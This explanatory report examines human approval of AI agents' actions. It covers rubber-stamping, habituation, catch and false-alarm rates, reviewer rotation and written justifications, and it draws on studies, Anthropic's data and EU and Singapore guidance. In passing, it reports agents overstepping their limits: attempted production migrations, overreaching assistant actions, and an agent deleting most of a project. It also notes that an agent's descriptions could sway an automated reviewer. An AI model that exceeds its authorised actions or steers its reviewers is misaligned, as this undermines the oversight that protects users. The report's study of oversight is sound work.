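# Reviewer Rotation and Required Rationales in Human Approval of AI Actions

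## What does a person do when approving an AI system's action?

Many AI systems can propose an action but are not allowed to carry it out until a person approves it. The point where the system must wait is called an approval gate, and the person who decides is the reviewer. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in each decision. Approval gates matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database, because an agent's mistake can delete or publish something before anyone has read its output. The weakness of approval gates is that reviewers may rubber-stamp actions, approving them without examining them. Two proposed remedies are to rotate reviewers and to make each decision take more effort, chiefly by requiring a written reason.

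### One request

Suppose a developer has asked a coding agent to let customers store a second delivery address. The agent edits some files and then needs approval to run `npm run migrate`, a shell command that applies a scripted change to a database, called a migration. In Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the developer sees a small box. According to Anthropic's documentation, the box contains a short description of the command, the command itself, a line noting that it requires approval, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and up to four answers.

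The approval box may not show her which database the command will reach. The address is usually in a configuration file, so the same command can alter a disposable test copy on one machine and the live customer records on another. She would also need to know what the migration script contains (adding a column is usually harmless, but dropping one destroys data), whether a recent backup exists, who else uses the database, and whether her original request covered this step. She has to leave the box and open files to find out.

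Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations against a production database among the company's own internal incidents. It also describes agents that misjudge the "blast radius" of an action, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. An agent that has made this mistake will probably repeat it in the description that the developer reads. Anthropic also built an automated reviewer to do the developer's job of approving actions, but it hid the agent's descriptions and explanations from that reviewer so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision.

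If she answers "Yes", the command runs once. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule for later sessions in the same repository, the project's store of code. The rule matches the text of the command, so next month's migration would run without her approval even if its script deleted a table. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs the command and hands later decisions to a classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions in her place. "No" blocks the command. It also stops the agent's turn unless she attaches a comment, in which case the agent receives the comment as the reason for the denial and continues working. She can also attach a comment to a plain "Yes", but Claude Code doesn't require one for either answer.

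Claude Code shows this box in its Manual mode. Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions, and Anthropic says its classifier blocks production deploys and migrations unless the user has specifically authorised them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes comparable controls for its coding agent, Codex, including an approval policy that sets when the agent must ask before it acts, for instance before it uses the network. The user answers by default, though OpenAI also offers a reviewer agent for eligible requests. Automated review therefore takes over much of the routine approval work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include a migration of live customer records.

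*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and names four things a person needs when approving an AI system's actions: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. The developer has control, and she has time to intervene because the command does not run until she responds. She lacks much of the necessary knowledge and observation unless she seeks out more information.

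### Three settings

The developer in the example approves her own agent's steps. She set the task, so she knows better than anyone what she wanted, but she also wants it finished, and the requests interrupt her other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the load at dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee such agents. The developers put in most of their effort before and after the agent's run, setting limits, drafting plans with the agent and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work, and they skimmed its logs when they looked at them. One said that with an unfamiliar library they would usually have to trust the model. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company and most delegated small tasks, so people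 who leave agents running for hours may behave differently.

Code review comes later and involves someone else. The agent submits its finished work as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a shared project, and a colleague approves it, asks for changes or only comments. The colleague can take hours to review the code before it enters the shared project, but has to work out the purpose of code that no person wrote. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues compared this to reading somebody else's handwriting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of review in public repositories and found that repeat reviewers came to approve more and comment less.

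An official who decides about a person usually receives a recommendation from a machine that is not waiting for permission to act. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The official could in principle decide without the machine, which the developer approving her agent's actions can't really do. A wrong decision harms a third person, and the harm may never come to light, since nobody can observe what a man in custody would have done if released.

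These differences limit how well a finding from one setting applies to others. Rotation requires a pool of reviewers. Software teams and police forces have one, but a developer working alone at her terminal has nobody to swap with unless her employer sends the request to someone else. The burden of a required rationale also varies. Two minutes spent writing a reason is a small addition to a custody decision but a large one to a prompt that she would otherwise answer in a second or two.

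### Four ways that scrutiny fails

Habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence, is one of several possible causes of careless approval. A reviewer looks less closely at the hundredth identical approval prompt than at the first because nothing bad followed the other ninety-nine.

Approval fatigue is a newer and looser term for the loss of scrutiny that follows many approval requests. Anthropic uses it to describe users who have clicked "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The closest thing to a classic experiment on it is a test Anthropic reported in August 2026, in which paid testers caught fewer planted dangerous commands the more prompts they had already answered. Habituation, tiredness or the wish to get the job done could each produce that result, so the term describes a symptom without identifying its cause.

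Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The EDPS paper cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. This problem depends on what the machine recommends and how much the reader trusts it, so it could occur on the first case of the morning.

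The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection during a long watch. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to study why British Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. He built a test in which people watched a clock hand for more than two hours and reported its occasional irregular movements. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* recounts that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive that long without making mistakes. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that the decline was robust after the first half hour. They also report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

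Mackworth's results probably apply better to a person who monitors an agent's running log than to one who answers separate approval prompts. His watchers could miss a signal by doing nothing, but an approval prompt stops the work until somebody answers.

These problems need different remedies. A break should help a reviewer who has been monitoring for a long time, but it would do little for automation bias, because she would trust the system just as much when she returned. The EDPS paper suggests addressing automation bias by showing how confident the system is in each prediction and training people in its strengths and weaknesses. Approval fatigue calls for fewer requests, and requiring a written paragraph at every prompt might well make it worse. Habituation might lessen if the prompt looked different or went to a reviewer who had not seen a hundred like it.

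In practice, these four problems can overlap. Klein and Feltmate recount that some early theories attributed the vigilance decrement to habituation, and a developer at her sixtieth prompt of the day may suffer from all four at once. Usage figures help somewhat in telling them apart. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts. If they simply deferred to the machine, they would presumably approve the plans too. The comparison is rough, though, since a user may reject a plan merely because she prefers another design, and most permission prompts probably concern harmless commands.

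Reviewers sometimes make bad approvals even when they are paying attention. A developer who does not know a library cannot judge code that uses it, however carefully she reads. An official may see an error and still follow the machine because, as the EDPS paper points out, people fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right. Rotating reviewers or requiring a written rationale does not supply the knowledge the developer lacks or the authority the official lacks.

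### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Judging whether a safeguard works requires both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. The catch rate is the share of unacceptable proposals that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable proposals that she rejects. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are harmless.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
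|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 6 of 990 | 13 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Suppose reviewers A and B each approve 985 of 1,000 requests and reject 15. Ten of the 1,000 are harmful, and A approves one of those while B approves eight. Their approval rates are identical, and overall accuracy is hardly a better guide. B is right 97.9% of the time, but someone who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time.

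Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%), and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through reflexively. Anthropic may be right, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it, since careful reviewers of mostly harmless requests would also approve nearly everything. The stronger evidence is the 13.6% catch rate for dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, which the company could calculate only because it had planted the commands itself.

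The false-alarm rate matters both because needless refusals are a problem and because it helps explain why a reviewer's catch rate is falling. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, to separate two explanations. If the reviewer has become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, her catches fall and her false alarms rise. If she has become more willing to approve, both fall. Klein and Feltmate add that she may have stopped looking for a while, which also lowers both and is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. When false alarms are close to zero from the start, they can't fall much further, and the explanations become impossible to tell apart. Reviewers reject only 3% of approval requests in all, so their false-alarm rate is already close to zero.

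The two rates also trade off against each other. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, a fast filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone caught 93.4% of a set of real overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but also lowered the catch rate to 83%. The catch rates are approximate because the set held only 52 overreaching actions. A human reviewer told to be stricter faces the same trade-off, so a safeguard that leads reviewers to reject more of both kinds of action has not necessarily improved their judgement.

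### The two safeguards

Reviewer rotation moves reviewers between agents, tasks or duties according to a rule, so that no one reviews the same stream of actions indefinitely. Its advocates expect someone newer to a stream to examine it more closely than someone who has been approving its actions for months.

Friction is effort or delay that a designer adds to a decision so that the reviewer will think before answering. Its main form is the required rationale, a written reason the reviewer must give before her decision takes effect.

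## What happens to scrutiny when people approve AI work again and again?

People who review AI work repeatedly tend to approve more of it over time, but it is harder to establish whether they also examine it less. Approval rates rise when reviewers stop looking, but also when the agents improve or when reviewers learn that their early suspicions were unfounded. Most studies count approvals or ask people how carefully they read, and only a few include actions that the researchers knew to be wrong.

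### Approval rises with experience

The most detailed field data come from a preprint by Yu and colleagues. It uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity). Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had reviewed ten or more of these pull requests. These reviewers wrote a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, though half of the reviewers wrote 17 or fewer each.

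When each person's reviews were split into an early and a late part, approvals made up 30.1% of the early reviews and 36.8% of the late ones. Between the two parts, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. When the reviews were sorted into tenths by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate was 27.9% in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last.

The second comparison is less reliable. The paper says the researchers pooled all the reviews and ordered them by their place in each reviewer's sequence. If they did this literally, the last tenth contains only reviews by people who wrote many, because someone who wrote 17 reviews has no sixtieth review. Those people may have approved more readily from the start. Comparing the early and late parts of each person's own sequence avoids this problem. That comparison gives nearly the same result when every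 reviewer counts equally (30.5% to 36.6%), so a rise of about six points is the safer estimate.

Most of the reviews were comments without a verdict. Between the first tenth and the last, these comments fell from about 61% to 52% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The drop in comments therefore accounts for more than half of the rise in approvals' share of reviews. A pull request may go through several rounds of comments before someone approves it. If the agents began to need fewer rounds, approvals would make up a larger share of reviews even if reviewers approved the same code in the end.

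Yu and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that the agents had improved during 2025, in which case approval should follow the date more closely than the reviewer's own experience. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. Approval rose with experience for 65% of these reviewers. It rose with the date for 46%, about what chance would give. This favours experience only weakly, because a reviewer's review count rises over time and the two effects are hard to separate with only about 17 reviews per person.

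The other explanation was that later pull requests were easier to judge. The median number of lines changed did not fall over the months, so they were not easier simply because they were smaller. But size is a poor guide to quality, which the researchers could not measure. They note that all four main agents were updated during 2025 and concede that if the code improved, approving more of it was rational. Some reviewers may also have started out too strict. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those written by people.

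### Do reviewers also read less?

As a more direct measure of what reviewers do, Yu and colleagues counted the comments reviewers attached to particular lines of code. The average fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, a drop of 22%, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues think this pattern fits habituation better than justified trust. They argue that a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as deeply as before.

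That argument has weaknesses. A comment usually records a problem or a question, so better code will get fewer comments even from someone who reads every line. Requests for changes also presumably come with more comments than approvals do, so a reviewer who starts approving more often will write less, however closely she reads. This alone could produce much of the link between rising approval and falling comments. It is also not obvious that someone with good reason to trust an agent should keep inspecting its work as deeply as before.

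Reviewers can also check code without leaving a comment. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Broken code can pass tests, but a reviewer who relies on them is still doing some checking.

The review times are even harder to interpret. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early part to 13.5 hours in the late part, although reviewers who approved by reflex might be expected to respond sooner. Yu and colleagues suggest that backlogs grew, so pull requests waited longer and were then read less actively. But the delay includes time spent in the queue, and the researchers had no record of how long anyone spent reading. Slower reviews also weren't noticeably more likely to end in approval (the correlation was 0.08, which chance could easily produce), so there is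 little sign that backlogs pushed people into approving.

The study found a modest rise in approval and a fall in written comments. Nobody checked the approved code for defects, so the study cannot show what share of defects reviewers caught in early or late reviews.

### Leniency towards agents as a class

Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. Approval of human code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose until it stood about ten points higher. These reviewers therefore don't seem to have grown lenient in general, since they should then have approved more human code too.

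They also looked at 108 people who had reviewed the work of two or more agents. If one agent's code had improved, approval should have risen mainly for that agent. The table gives the percentage-point change in approval rate from early to late reviews. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which the paper gives only for the full group.

| Agent | All repeat reviewers | Reviewers of two or more agents |
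|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | +9.1 (5.8 to 12.3) | +9.8 |
| Devin | +3.8 (−0.8 to 8.3) | +8.7 |
| Codex | +1.8 (−6.4 to 9.6) | +9.4 |
| Cursor | −1.4 (−14.8 to 10.3) | −10.3 |

Among reviewers who had dealt with several agents, approval rose by nearly the same amount for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Together with the figures for human code, this suggests that reviewers become more lenient toward agent work in general. If so, a reviewer used to Copilot would carry some of that leniency over to Devin, which complicates the paper's advice to rotate reviewers.

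The support for this reading is thin. The right-hand column rests on 75 combinations of a reviewer and an agent, some with as few as five reviews, so some of the shifts compare two or three early reviews with two or three late ones. According to the paper, only one or two combinations allow a direct comparison within the same reviewer. The column seems mostly to compare some people's change towards Copilot with other people's change towards Devin, which doesn't show that any one person softened towards both. Cursor moved the other way, though on only ten combinations. In the larger group, the similarity disappears, as only Copilot shows a clear rise and the figure for Codex is close to zero.

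The comparison with human code has different problems. It tracks monthly averages, not individual reviewers. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of work, only 26 had reviewed enough of the agents' work in both periods for a person-by-person test. The kind of code people wrote may also have changed. If developers gave their easy jobs to agents and kept the hard ones, approval would have risen for agents and fallen for people even if the reviewers hadn't changed. And if several agents improved at about the same time, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more work from all of them.

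### Tests with actions that people should refuse

An experimenter who knows the right answer to each request can measure scrutiny more directly. For its test with planted commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, including about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

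That fall cannot be due to better agents, because the planted commands were dangerous whenever they appeared. Anthropic's automatic classifier judged the same commands equally well throughout the session, so the late ones were probably no harder to recognise. This is the best available evidence that scrutiny of AI actions drops with repetition.

The result is still open to doubt. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group, whether it placed the command at random, or the false-alarm rate, which would help explain the fall. The testers' own files were also not at risk. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making its classifier the default, so it had an interest in the humans doing poorly.

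Even near the start of a session, before many prompts could have worn them down, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts without scrutiny from their own jobs. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Repetition within the session increased the misses, but it can't account for most of them.

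scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* offers a rougher check, based on about 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or blocked an agent's commands. According to TechFeed, a Japanese-language technology site, players missed more threats late in a session. They did far better overall than Anthropic's testers, probably because they knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. They also raised many false alarms, with 45% blocking a routine command that clears old build files. The game's author accepts that several prompts lacked the context needed to judge them, so some of the "misses" are disputes about the right answer.

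Neither test included people who work outside software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 such people in August 2026 and had each supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some participants answered a prompt for every action. Others were prompted only about the ten actions that an AI model had selected as worth asking about, which included all seven overreaching ones. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask or must never do it.

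| | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when shown | Overreach carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40% |
| Model decides what to ask | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46% |
| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60% |

Standing rules weakened people's control, although Yan had expected them to strengthen it. After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that answered every prompt. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw.

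The approval rates in the middle column come from an exploratory analysis. The last rate may be too high, because people with rules saw an overreaching action only if they had chosen "ask" for it, and their prompts may have left out the actions they disliked most. This selection cannot explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreaching actions in this group went ahead when the total includes those that "never" rules blocked.

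Under ordinary prompts, people approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or the 40.3% shown in the table. They refused about 60% of the overreaching actions but only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. Approval varied widely by action, with 88% letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight and 21% letting it announce their travels in public. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not it would hurt anyone, and many people might welcome the phone call. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate for overreaching actions drops to 32%.

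Yan did not report whether participants became more lenient as the simulated day went on, and 18 prompts in a study of about 11 minutes may be too few for fatigue to matter. Both groups with fewer prompts approved more, so the results give no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter. Participants with standing rules had answered sample questions before the day began, and they later received prompts for 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of these. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have paid too little attention, but the experiment doesn't show which.

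### Which requests still get attention?

Reviewers can become less careful on average and still look closely at requests that seem risky or unexpected. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected.

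The interviews suggest some reasons why reviewers become less careful. One developer worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all alike and "stopped caring". Another was usually rushing to deliver something and so approved requests without much thought. A third developer, however, became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. Several relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could do little damage, so their reduced scrutiny was partly a judgement about risk.

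These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that 33.6% understates the decline. Respondents were recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong feelings about agents may be over-represented. Anthropic's test also casts doubt on how well selective attention works. If three-quarters of developers slowed down for dangerous requests, one would expect them to catch far more than 17% of plainly dangerous commands, even early in a session. The two groups differ, and people may take more care with their own files than with a stranger's test project, but it is also easier to report checking deletions closely than to notice one in the middle of a task.

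### People who switch the prompts off

An approval rate counts only the actions that users are still asked to approve. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any script in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. In all, 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

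These changes make it risky to infer a trend from the two approval rates Anthropic has published, 93% in its earlier article on auto mode and 97% in August 2026. The second figure may reflect growing carelessness, but it may just as well reflect a different mix of users and commands, since everyone who writes a rule removes some prompts from the count. Anthropic explains in neither article how it calculated its figure.

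Anthropic also examined how habits change with experience in a February 2026 study of agent autonomy. A summary on jc-aiwiki, a secondary source, puts the use of automatic approval at about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Some of those interruptions probably replaced refusals, since people who no longer approve each step have to interrupt to stop anything. The interruptions suggest that experienced users still kept some watch on the agent after they stopped checking every action. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caveat that Claude Code required manual approval by default. Part of the shift may therefore come from users who preferred a more independent agent and changed the settings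 as they became familiar with what Claude could do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. Most came from GitHub, where users post bug reports. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand, and an AI agent then labelled the full set for them to check. A report could have several causes. The model's own errors contributed to 168 reports, failures of the surrounding software to 218, and user review to 105.

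The researchers attribute 80 of those 105 to automatic approval. Some users had turned on what developers call "YOLO mode", which lets the agent run without asking. Zhong and colleagues say users did this because of the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but a bug report rarely shows why someone changed a setting months earlier. In one case, a Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could tidy up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project without showing a prompt that the user could have reviewed.

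In 31 reports, some of which also appear among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The classification has no separate label for users who approved a clear warning without reading it, so these reports cannot show how often that happens. They also cannot show how often agents cause damage, because people seldom file a report when a command works correctly.

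## Who recommends rotation and written reasons, and who uses them?

Official guidance mentions reviewer rotation and written reasons only briefly. Singapore's government suggests written reasons for high-risk approvals, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists rotation in a checklist. Neither cites a test of the measure it recommends. Few companies describe using either measure where people approve AI actions, and several large vendors are instead asking for fewer approvals.

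### Written reasons in Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a guide for organisations that deploy AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

IMDA advises organisations to require a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a payment. It advises the same for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its assigned work. For a simple request, the reviewer can approve or reject it. If the agent has drawn up a complex plan, it may be better for the reviewer to edit the plan before the agent carries it out. For high-risk actions, reviewers "can be required to provide an additional written justification before approving or rejecting".

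The words "can be" make this optional for organisations. A reviewer would have to justify rejections as well as approvals. IMDA does not explain what an adequate justification contains, who should read it, or what should happen when a reviewer types a single word just to proceed. It cites no study of written justifications in this passage.

To address alert fatigue and automation bias, the same part of IMDA's framework recommends training, reviewers who know the subject, and regular audits, which can include tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how fast they respond. It does not mention rotation. It also advises keeping approval requests short and clear, without long logs. That should help a busy reviewer, but someone who has seen only a short summary may be able to do little more than repeat it in a justification.

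The framework includes accounts of how companies handle approvals. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent, although CodeBuddy asks again if a later command of the same kind looks suspicious. It also explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. X0PA, a recruitment software company, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters and gives them a score and a rationale for each candidate's ranking. Both products provide explanations to a person who supplies only the decision. Neither account mentions reviewers writing down their reasons or taking turns.

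### Rotation in the EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, includes the item "Operators are rotated across tasks to avoid habituation". This item is in the part that covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess their own oversight of automated systems, but the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of legal compliance.

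The EDPS does not say how often operators should rotate, how many are needed, or which tasks they should move between. "Across tasks" could mean that reviewers swap streams of cases, or that a reviewer alternates between checking the system and doing other work. The checklist also includes a maximum workload for each shift, "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions, and periodic tests of how operators decide without the system. An institution that adopted all of these measures at once could not easily tell whether rotation had helped.

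The lack of a cited test is a little surprising, because the checklist builds on the EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight, which states that the design of oversight must be based on evidence. That paper cites research for some measures, such as a finding that operators who experience system failures during training show less automation bias. For rotation, it cites only a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who draws on a theory of democracy in which institutions earn trust by planning for error and self-interest.

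Laux recommends term limits or rotation for supervisory roles such as auditors and review panels, to keep them impartial and stop them from drifting towards the interests of the organisation they supervise. Preventing habituation is a different purpose. Either problem can occur without the other; for example, a reviewer with no conflict of interest may still stop reading what they approve. The two problems probably also develop at different speeds, so an argument for replacing auditors every few years gives little support to swapping reviewers every few hours.

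On written reasons, the EDPS paper notes only that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output. Unlike IMDA's suggestion, this would leave approval quicker than rejection. Under the checklist, institutions should record every override and be able to trace decisions to their grounds, but operators do not have to write a reason before a decision takes effect.

### What does EU law require?

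Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding law, but it mentions neither rotation nor written reasons. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest measure, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still follow a wrong recommendation. Similarly, in Klein and Feltmate's account of vigilance research, people still lost focus when urged to pay attention. But the law allows stronger measures. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and it can include controls that the organisation using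 the system puts in place. Rotation or written reasons could be one of those controls.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are probably among the main users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

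Like rotation, the two-person check brings in another person, but the same two people could check matches together for years. Its value depends partly on how independently they judge. The EDPS paper distinguishes a second reviewer who confirms or challenges a colleague's decision from two reviewers who judge the case without knowing each other's answer. According to the paper, the second arrangement is likely to reduce the influence of the first opinion. Article 14's "separately" seems closer to this second arrangement, although it does not expressly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer.

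These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Most coding agents probably fall outside both groups, so Article 14 would not protect a developer who approves shell commands even after those dates.

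### Rotation and friction in a research inventory

Researchers have gone further than regulators in recommending these safeguards. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention and skills that oversight requires. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society and co-wrote two of the oversight studies described earlier. Their position paper reports no experiment. It gathers measures from earlier research on automation and human-computer interaction, adds a few new ones, and sorts them into six groups.

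| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's; questions at high-stakes moments; explicit verification before a consequential step |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; reviewing related actions as a batch; automated checks |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times; planting known errors; auditing past decisions |
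| Training and exercises | Doing the task without AI; learning to notice one's own lapses |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotations; shifts |
| Role design | Choosing reviewers with the right expertise; keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the decision |

Mitchell and colleagues use "rotation" to mean moving a person between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. A radiologist might read some scans unaided, for example, which would keep her in practice but wouldn't necessarily have anyone new review the AI's work. They use "shifts" to mean sharing the oversight of a long or high-stakes task among several people so that each can rest. For an agent that runs all day, shifts are closer to what most people would call rotating reviewers. The paper also suggests that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining, so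 people would move when their performance dropped as well as on a schedule.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks and rotations remain effective as a reviewer's judgement declines, because they do not depend on that judgement. This is an advantage over advising reviewers to take a break when tired, since a schedule applies whether or not they notice their own fatigue. But a schedule only guarantees that the reviewer is replaced, and the paper does not test whether the replacement catches more errors at an AI approval gate.

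The paper's nearest equivalent to a required rationale is the "reasoning probe", an on-screen question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The paper does not specify that the reviewer must write an answer or that the action must wait for one. Reviewers may find it harder to use a stock phrase for a pointed question than for an empty box marked "reason", though a reviewer who saw the same question fifty times would presumably find a stock answer to it too.

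Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the decision. This conflicts with how coding agents normally work, because the developer who approves her own agent's commands wants the task finished. Following the recommendation literally would require a second person to answer every approval prompt, and that person would know much less than the developer about what she had asked the agent to do.

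One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while following a plan as it unfolds. It adds that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. It also cites brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people using language models, but those people were writing essays, so the recordings are weak evidence about approving actions.

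They partly accept the objection that better tools would solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system more than it deserves, and that no interface can fully relieve the fatigue of a long session. This is a good argument for considering organisational measures such as rotation, because a reviewer may be too tired to read even a well-designed prompt.

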